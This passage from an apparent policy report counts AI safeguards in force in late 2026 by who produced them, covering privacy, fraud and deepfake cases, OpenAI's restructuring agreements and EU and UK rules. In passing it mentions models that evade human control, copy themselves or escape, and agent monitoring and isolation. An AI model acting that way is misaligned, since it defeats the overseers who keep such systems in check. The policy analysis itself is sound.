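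Crediting lawsuits with every change a developer made under pressure would reverse the result, because lawsuits would then account for three of the five safeguards. That majority would disappear if OpenAI's two measures were counted as one, leaving lawsuits with two of four.

The alternative rule is also hard to apply consistently. Tulfo and Liu report that lawsuits over children's deaths helped prompt the wave of state bills. If pressure from lawsuits is enough to credit the courts with OpenAI's parental controls, it could also be enough to credit them with state laws, even though judges did not write those laws and cannot enforce the company's policies.

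## Case history: privacy, fraud and fake imagery

When a judge or regulator orders a company to stop selling a product, the company's motive for stopping is clear. American privacy and fraud cases have led to several such orders, most of them under laws older than the AI tools involved. Congress passed a new law on fake intimate imagery in 2025, but it regulates the sharing of images much more than the software that makes them.

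### Clearview and the Illinois biometric law

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, measures each face and sells a search engine that finds other pictures of the same person. Most people first heard of the company in January 2020, when The New York Times exposed it, as Wainer recounts in *Take It at Face Value*. Its database has since grown to more than 60 billion images, which police use to identify people, according to National Law Review.

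Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act had required consent for this kind of collection since 2008. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the act and settled in 2022. Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* presents the settlement as proof that a state privacy law can protect people, and the limits on private sales do extend beyond Illinois.

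A second group of lawsuits sought money for nearly everyone in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, partly because the ACLU settlement had closed off private customers, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. The lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company instead. Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025) reports that a federal judge approved the deal in March 2025 and valued the stake at $51.75 million. The people whose privacy Clearview had allegedly violated would have received more money if its face-search business grew.

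On July 13, 2026, an appeals court cancelled the approval of the Clearview settlement. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) explain in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* that the deal gave people in Illinois ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had separately represented the people who would get one share. Two of them had also complained that the deal put no limits on Clearview's conduct, but the court held that a fair settlement doesn't necessarily have to include such limits.

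The lasting safeguard is therefore the ACLU settlement. It leaves people's faces in the database and lets police outside Illinois keep searching it. Its ban on sales to Illinois police ends in 2027.

### Rite Aid and orders to delete models

The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour. Employees who trusted a false match followed customers around the store, searched them or called the police. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy or taken reasonable steps to train its staff (Inside Privacy, *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*).

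The United States had no general federal law on facial recognition, so the FTC used its old power against unfair business practices, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) describes. Rite Aid agreed in a settlement to a five-year ban on using the technology, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). It also had to delete customers' images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell the outside companies involved to do the same.

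Deleting only the images would have let those companies keep much of what they had gained. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the examples, and deleting the examples afterward doesn't change the weights. Engineers have no fully reliable way to remove the influence of particular photographs except to train a new model without them. In 2021 the FTC had used the same remedy against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that built facial recognition models from its users' pictures.

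A deletion order can deter a company more than a fine because it destroys the product that the company broke the law to build. But it covers only models developed with the unlawful data. A vendor that had trained its main model on other photographs could delete Rite Aid's images and keep selling that model. Deletion is also harder to justify for a large model trained mostly on lawful data, since it would destroy the lawful work too.

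The Rite Aid order probably protected few shoppers directly. The company said it had stopped using the technology more than three years before the settlement. It was already bankrupt when it accepted the ban (Fortune, 2023), and it closed its last stores in October 2025. The order didn't bind other retailers, though they could read it as a warning.

### Cloned voices on the telephone

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. On February 8 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using them.

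The FCC didn't need a new law because Congress had already restricted artificial voices, whatever technology produced them. But the ruling came too late to apply to the New Hampshire calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, which prohibits callers from displaying a false number to deceive people. He told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges over the calls.

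The ruling became less secure that month. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law when people sue under it. A judge can still agree that a cloned voice is artificial, which seems the natural reading, but a defendant can now argue otherwise.

The case against the telephone company, Lingo Telecom, may have done more to stop similar calls. A caller's carrier attaches a digital signature to the call that rates how confident the carrier is that the caller may use the displayed number. Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating without properly checking. It paid $1 million and agreed to verify its customers and the numbers they use. A carrier that does these checks can block a call that displays a false number before anyone hears the cloned voice, but the checks don't help if a scammer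 calls from a number he is entitled to use.

Banks can intervene later, when a deceived customer tries to send money. The Treasury's financial crimes office warned them in November 2024 about fake identity documents and videos made with AI. But federal rules generally require a bank to refund a transfer that a thief made without permission, and usually don't require it to refund one that a customer made because a cloned voice fooled her. The customer often bears the loss in the second case, so banks have less financial reason to stop those transfers.

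### False claims about AI

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases in which it used its power against deceptive practices. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may no longer make such claims without evidence. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised that its program for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, although the program had been only 53% accurate in testing.

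FTC orders like these normally last 20 years, so both companies remain bound in 2026. The FTC had also barred Rytr, another company from the 2024 group, from offering a service that could write detailed customer reviews from almost no information. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled that order, saying that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

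The cancelled order addressed the use of AI to produce lies, which is closer to the fraud in the present-harm statement than the lies about AI that the two surviving orders protect customers from. In September 2026 the FTC was still considering a proposal to change its rule on impersonating businesses and government agencies, because platforms' advertising systems may help such scams spread, according to Newsroom America.

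### The Take It Down Act

By 2023, 48 states had some law against sharing intimate images without consent, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a national one. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill that passed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its supporters included Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* also credits strong support from First Lady Melania Trump and overwhelming majorities from both parties.

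The act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or fake. A year later, it also began requiring websites and apps where users post content to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

The FTC enforces the removal duty. It wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to Take It Down* says one complaint is enough if it shows a valid request and an image still online, so violations should be easy to prove. Even so, the FTC doesn't appear to have sued any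 platform under the act by late November 2026.

The removal duty has a large gap because it starts only when the victim asks. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) warns that people struggle to find out whether a fake of them exists. An app that makes a nude picture and gives it only to the user probably has nothing to remove. According to the same article, people had downloaded such "nudify" apps 483 million times by April 2026.

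Platforms can do more than the law requires by using hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images, to automatically block new uploads of a picture they have removed. The FTC recommends this method. Two free services, StopNCII and Take It Down, help victims get images removed. These tools work for real photographs as well as fakes.

Early evidence suggests that passing the law didn't deter many people who share fakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three websites before and after the House passed the bill on April 28, 2025. To estimate what would have happened in each deepfake section without the bill's passage, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site that had followed a similar trend. One site's deepfake section got about 737 more posts a week than expected. A 4chan board got about 3,294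 more, and 86% of the opening posts they sampled there were requests for someone to make a fake.

The paper sometimes attributes these increases to the law's passage, but the data don't establish that. MrDeepfakes, a major deepfake site, shut down a week after the vote, and its users may have moved to the three sites studied. On one of those sites, the rise began before the vote. The data also end in September 2025, more than seven months before platforms had to remove anything, so the study can't show whether the 48-hour rule works.

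### What xAI changed in Grok

In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began letting all users create and edit images. Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask it to remove the clothes from a stranger's photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized pictures in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, counting only images of women. Neither figure gives the number of victims, since one person could appear in many pictures.

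X first limited image-making to paying customers. On January 14, 2026, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes for anyone. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis wherever that is illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom was investigating X, and California had just announced its own investigation. Any of these could have influenced the decision.

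California made its strongest demand afterwards, on January 16, when its attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images and to report its progress within five days. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites state laws on digitally created sexual images and child abuse material, and the older law on unfair competition. The attorney general threatened legal action, but his letter did not have the force of a court order.

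The restrictions count as xAI's product, but lawmakers have unusual influence over one of them, a block that applies only where an image is illegal. It will cover more users whenever another legislature bans such images. TechSpot reported that people could easily get around the editing block, and Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people.

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia says the January announcement was misleading because the app and website still made the images, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia's argument resembles the FTC's theory against DoNotPay, except that the disputed claims concern safety. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and an order against further ones. The AI company, now called SpaceX Super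 Intelligence, blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened its protections, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). No judge has ruled on either suit.

### Old powers and new laws

The table lists the main safeguards from these cases that were in force in late 2026.

| Harm | Safeguard | Legal basis | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss | Limits on Clearview's sales | Illinois law of 2008 | State court |
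| Privacy loss | Rite Aid order | FTC's power over unfair practices | Federal court and FTC |
| Fraud | Consent rule for AI voices | Robocall law of 1991 | FCC |
| Fraud | DoNotPay and Workado orders | FTC's power over deceptive practices | FTC |
| Fake imagery | Take It Down Act | New federal law | Congress |
| Fake imagery | Grok's image restrictions | None required | Developer |

Old laws worked for privacy and fraud when they described the harmful conduct broadly enough to include a new tool. Section 230 gave platforms that hosted fake images a stronger defence, so Congress had to pass a law requiring them to remove the images. The lawsuits over Grok may show that older law can still apply to a company whose own software makes the image.

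Courts and established regulators produced four of the six safeguards, all of them against privacy loss or fraud. That majority depends on which safeguards are counted. Legal actions may be overrepresented because they leave public records, which a company's filters and account bans often don't. Virginia says most major developers already prevented their products from making sexualized images, and OpenAI has banned networks of scammers. Adding a row for each of these would give courts and regulators four of eight. Then removing the orders over false advertising, where the harm came from claims about AI, would leave them with three of seven.

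## Counterexamples and safeguards that serve both purposes

Federal and state officials have used powers older than modern AI to impose safeguards against catastrophic risks on leading developers, in one case two years before SB 53 became law. These are counterexamples to the claimed split, under which courts and established regulators have almost no part in preventing AI catastrophes. Developers have also adopted rules against fraud, bias and child abuse that no court ordered.

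### Old powers against catastrophic risk

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report the training, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the order could have covered specialised biology models that the three state laws will probably not cover. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control.

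In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finished a permanent rule. The reporting duty was a clear counterexample to the catastrophic-risk statement while it lasted. But it only required companies to tell the government about dangerous models, and the public record doesn't show that any report led a company to delay or change one.

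OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware are still in force. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to know that those of California and Delaware wouldn't object. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

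In October 2025 OpenAI accepted safety conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can make OpenAI reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. When the for-profit's directors decide safety questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit's board.

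OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. Under the convention for settlements, the attorneys general therefore count as the producers of this safeguard, though they mostly preserved an existing arrangement. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's powers in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee already had. The memorandum may also protect that power only weakly, since it requires OpenAI to give notice of material changes to the committee's authority but doesn't explicitly require the attorney general's approval.

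The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony but notes that nobody has disclosed when or why these delays happened. Some may have come before the agreements, in which case the attorneys general deserve no credit for them.

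The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI has met some of the formal conditions. The agreement required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took that role on September 9, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company's first year under the deal. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

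California's November suit over the attack relies on other laws, so the agreement's safety terms remain untested in court.

### Developers' rules against present harms

A usage policy is a contract term that limits what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit fraud, non-consensual intimate images and the sexual exploitation of children. They also prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions about employment without human review. That rule covers employers in states with no law on AI hiring. To enforce it, however, OpenAI has to detect violations, which is difficult when the decision happens in the customer's own software.

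Developers also test their models for bias and publish the results in system cards, another name for model cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 includes results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi with a phone, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using it. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. The test is a safeguard only if the company acts on a bad result, and a good result is weak evidence of how the model would rank job applicants.

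In April 2024 ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI, made commitments on child sexual abuse material. The child protection group Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human organised the commitments. A few months earlier, Stanford researchers had found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers used to train image generators. The companies promised to remove this material from their training data and to test models before release. They also promised to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, because a model that learns from both can combine them. Legislatures deserve some credit because they had already made possessing these images a crime, but criminal law didn't specify how a developer could keep a model from generating new ones.

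Content provenance is a record of where an image, video or recording came from. Many developers attach signed data that identifies a file as AI-generated, though a screenshot usually removes it. Google also hides a watermark in the content itself. OpenAI began attaching signed data to images in early 2024, before California passed its AI Transparency Act. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes the act as requiring covered companies to offer users a visible label. A label could help someone recognise a fake video of her boss asking for money. It helps the victim of a fake nude much less, because the picture is humiliating even if viewers know it is fake.

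Courts and established regulators produced none of these four measures. The measures vary in strength, and the pledges count as safeguards only where companies have carried them out, but together they add to the evidence against the statement about present harms.

### Measures with two purposes

The same safeguard can sometimes protect against both catastrophic risks and present harms. Monitoring user accounts for signs of hacking does this, while a classifier that recognises only instructions for growing a virus addresses just catastrophic risks.

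The White House commitments of July 2023 covered both kinds of harm in a single promise. The companies agreed to test their models for bias and discrimination, and for the ability to copy themselves or to help with cyberattacks or biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Among the other promises, protecting model weights mainly addresses catastrophic risk, while labelling AI-generated audio and images mainly addresses fraud and fakes. One of the eight promises, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, wasn't a safeguard.

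Incident reports can also address both catastrophic risks and present harms. SB 53 lets companies and members of the public report safety incidents to the state (Governor of California, 2025). A loss of control that injured one person would qualify, although most of the law concerns mass harm. The law's whistleblower protection is narrower, so an engineer who reported that a chatbot was having sexual conversations with children would generally need protection under another law.

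Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed on May 27, 2026, is closer to a package of single-purpose laws than to one dual-purpose law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls it "a set of separate AI bills linked together". One part requires frontier developers to set up anonymous reporting channels for employees, investigate reports for catastrophic risk and act immediately to eliminate dangers (Holland & Knight, 2026). Another requires companies that run AI companions to detect and respond when users talk about harming themselves (Hunton, 2026). The law also covers automated hiring, social media and provenance data. Its 39 sections take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

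The act is titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety", but it also has a section on frontier models. Classifying the act by its title would miss that section, while counting each section separately would include it.

California's SB 813 raises the opposite problem, because its final text doesn't mention any particular harm. A state agency must set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

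An earlier, more specific version of the bill would have required certifiers to explain how they would reduce risks from cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and models that act or escape on their own, according to CalMatters. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That version could therefore have strengthened checks against catastrophe while making it harder for people with present injuries to sue. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it.

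The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before selling a covered audit in California and must meet standards of independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks compliance with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, some of the first compulsory audits under the new rules will be of children's chatbots, because Adam's Law requires audits from 2029 and SB 53 doesn't require any.

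The table shows which harms these texts mention.

| Text | Catastrophic risks | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in the 2023 executive order | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | None |
| 2023 White House commitments | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves | Bias, privacy loss, harm to children |
| California's agreement with OpenAI | Safety and security in general | Risks to teenagers |
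| Connecticut SB 5 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Self-harm, discrimination in hiring |
| California SB 813 | None | None |
| California AB 1405 | None in the official summary | None in the official summary |

OpenAI's agreement mentions teenagers, which is unexpected in a document about charitable assets. A month earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta had spoken with Sam Altman about a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and that conversation may explain the reference. The clause commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures", so it would be hard to enforce.

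### Three coding rules

A count needs a rule for measures like these. Three are reasonable.

- **Stated purpose.** Classify a measure by the harms its text mentions. Two people reading the same document should usually agree, but the rule can't place a text that mentions both kinds of harm or neither. Lawmakers can also change a measure's category by editing a list, as happened with SB 813. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, spoke of risks to humanity when the governor signed it, according to CIO Dive, but the law doesn't.
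- **Main harm.** Classify a measure by the harm it does most to reduce. This is closer to what people care about, but it requires a judgment that others may dispute. Account bans have so far mostly interrupted spying, data theft and extortion. Someone who expects AI to cause a far worse cyberattack could reasonably think that their main benefit is still to come.
- **Split credit.** Give half a point to each side when a measure reduces both kinds of harm. No one has to choose a main harm, but the equal shares are arbitrary. A measure that stops a thousand frauds and has a tiny chance of stopping a disaster gets the same half points as one that does the reverse.

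### A worked tally

The next table applies the three rules to twenty safeguards in force in late 2026. All except OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general come from the earlier case histories and the discussion of statutes. "C" means catastrophic risk and "P" means present harm.

| Safeguard | Producer | Stated purpose | Main harm | Split credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for biological weapons | Developers | C | C | C |
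| Limits on Astra's hacking abilities | Developer | C | C | Half each |
| Monitoring and bans of hackers' accounts | Developers | Both | P | Half each |
| OpenAI's monitoring and isolation of agents | Developer | C | C | C |
| SB 53 | Legislature | C | C | C |
| Filters on Fable after the Commerce order | Established regulator | C | C | Half each |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Established regulators | Both | C | Half each |
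| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | C | C | C |
| iTutorGroup settlement | Court and regulator | P | P | P |
| California's rules on automated hiring | Established regulator | P | P | P |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | City council | P | P | P |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | Legislature | P | P | P |
| California's SB 243 | Legislature | P | P | P |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors | Developer | P | P | P |
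| OpenAI's parental controls | Developer | P | P | P |
| Limits on Clearview's sales | Court | P | P | P |
| Rite Aid order | Court and regulator | P | P | P |
| Consent rule for AI voices | Established regulator | P | P | P |
| Take It Down Act | Legislature | P | P | P |
| Grok's image restrictions | Developer | P | P | P |

Account bans count as "both" under stated purpose because usage policies prohibit weapons development as well as fraud. The Fable entry is based on the assumption that Anthropic's agreement with the government requires it to keep the filters.

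Adding up the measures by producer gives these totals:

| Producer | Stated purpose: C | Stated purpose: P | Stated purpose: both | Main harm: C | Main harm: P | Split credit: C | Split credit: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Legislatures and city council | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Courts and established regulators | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
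| DNA suppliers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **12** | **2** | **7** | **13** | **6** | **14** |

Changing the counting rule affects only the rows for developers and for courts and regulators. Classifying safeguards by stated purpose leaves the account bans and OpenAI's agreements in the "both" column. Classifying them by the main harm they address moves the bans to present harm and the agreements to catastrophic risk. Splitting credit also gives courts and regulators half a point under present harm for Fable's filters, since those filters could stop a data thief too.

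Developers and SB 53 account for four of the six catastrophic-risk safeguards by stated purpose, four of seven by main harm and four of six with split credit. The catastrophic-risk statement is true under every rule, but narrowly. If the list also included the fixes that software companies made to DNA screening, the main-harm result would fall to four of eight, which isn't a majority. If OpenAI were credited with its restructuring agreements, on the grounds that its board had already given the committee its powers, that result would rise to five of seven.

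Courts and established regulators account for less than half of the present-harm safeguards on every count: five of twelve by stated purpose, five of thirteen by main harm and six of fourteen with split credit. The choice of twelve doesn't explain the result, because courts and regulators produced only seven of the 19 present-harm safeguards listed in the case-history tables. They would need at least six more for a majority, though unpublished settlements and state court files could contain that many.

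The tally illustrates how the rules work. It covers only a selection of measures and counts each one equally, even though they differ enormously in importance. For example, classifiers for biological weapons check conversations with some of the world's most popular chatbots, while the Rite Aid order bound a company that no longer has any stores.

This evidence does not support the claimed split, which requires both the claim about catastrophic risk and the claim about present harm to be true. It does support a narrower claim about catastrophic risk, that developers, joined by California's legislature in 2026, produced most of the safeguards that act directly on frontier models. No single group produced most of the protection against present harm. Courts and regulators led in privacy and fraud, lawmakers in hiring, and developers in children's use of chatbots.

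There is also some support for the claim that courts and regulators produced a larger share of the safeguards against present harm than of those against catastrophic risk. Their shares are 42% and 17% when safeguards are classified by stated purpose. They are 38% and 29% when safeguards are classified by main harm, but one more regulator's order against a catastrophic risk would close nearly all of that gap.

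## Comparison with the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and other countries

The twenty safeguards in the tally came almost entirely from American institutions and companies. American law makes some protections unusually easy to obtain through the courts. For example, injured people can join large class actions, and state attorneys general can sue under broad consumer protection laws. If those features explain who produces safeguards against present harms, other countries should show a different pattern. If developers lead on catastrophic risk because they control the models, they should lead on it wherever people use frontier models.

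### Why countries are not independent cases

Similar results from many countries would be weaker evidence than they seem, because some countries may have copied others. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who raised it about customs shared between societies.

The same few AI developers serve much of the world. A filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to grow a virus protects people in Italy as well as in the United States, but it is still one safeguard made by one company.

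Governments and companies also copy each other's rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine policies: six American state bills, the safety chapter of a European code, the companies' Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine include a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. CSIS sees this as "coevolution" between governments and companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for developers, draws mainly on the European code, but also on existing company policies and SB 53. An expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) said that Chile's AI bill closely follows the European Union's law.

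Differences between countries are therefore more informative than similarities. China comes closest to an independent case because its companies build their own leading models, though the Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed the Seoul commitments.

### One European law for both kinds of harm

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some practices, including building face databases from pictures scraped from the internet, as Clearview did. It also sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

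Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

"Systemic risk" is broader than the American laws' "catastrophic risk." CSIS notes that it also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so the same assessment can cover both a biological weapon and a present harm.

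### How Europe borrowed from developers

Independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists three chairs and six vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Developers, civil society groups and other experts commented on several drafts before the Commission published the final text on July 10, 2025.

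The chapter's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", a kind of document Anthropic had published almost two years earlier. The experts borrowed the form but asked for more than many companies had promised. For instance, the chapter covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's framework has no binding thresholds for either. It also commits companies not to proceed with a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, which SB 53 does not. But each company still proposes its own test of acceptable risk.

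OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties but may choose how. Schwab and colleagues write that signing can help a company demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption that it complies. A 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity across the EU.

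The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SB 53 gives California no comparable power to take a model off the market. A recall would still support the statement about catastrophic risks, since the Commission would order it under a statute on frontier models.

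The AI Act's present-harm provisions have been slower to take effect. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The amendment also added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The Act therefore already governs the most capable models but leaves discrimination by hiring software mainly to older equality and privacy law. The delay has made Europe fit the claimed split more closely than its legislators intended.

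### Italy's case against OpenAI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used it on March 30, 2023 to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing Italians' data, ten days after a leak of ChatGPT users' information. On April 11 it set conditions for lifting the ban. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, added an age check and let people opt out of having their data used for training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

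In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It said the company had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis for using personal data, had failed to report the leak to the Garante and had launched ChatGPT without age checks. On March 18, 2026, Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled that decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. The court didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

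The dispute was about the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company deals mainly with the authority of the EU country where it has its main office. Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish office on February 15, 2024, after the Italian case had begun but before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that the whole case should have moved, because an authority must be competent at the time it makes the final decision.

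*Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, argues that the Rome court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. If Ireland can't, there may be no authority that can act on ChatGPT's launch. The paper warns that DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could open an EU office just before a fine and escape in the same way. This prediction depends on a point of law that the EU's highest court hasn't settled. The Rome court noted that other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland, so an Irish decision could test the prediction.

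The protections OpenAI added in 2023 still count as an established regulator's safeguards despite the annulment, because OpenAI added them to satisfy a separate order, issued when it had no office in the EU. The Irish authority got a comparable result in 2024 when it asked a court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, which ended the case. After talks with the Irish authority, Meta also paused its AI training on Europeans' posts for almost a year. Unless its agreement with the authority was binding, that pause was Meta's own safeguard.

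The Garante has since tried to influence users as well, which does not change the software itself. Garante Privacy (2026) reports a formal warning to people who use Grok, ChatGPT and the "nudify" service Clothoff to make fakes from other people's voices or pictures.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, and companies choose which frontier models it tests. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also relies on agreements with developers. Developers therefore produce any safeguards that follow from either body's tests.

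British rules on present harms are stronger. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all of them in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model as such. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, and in November 2025 it fined the company behind a nudify website £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. The age-check rule helps keep children away from pornography but does little to protect the people whose pictures are altered.

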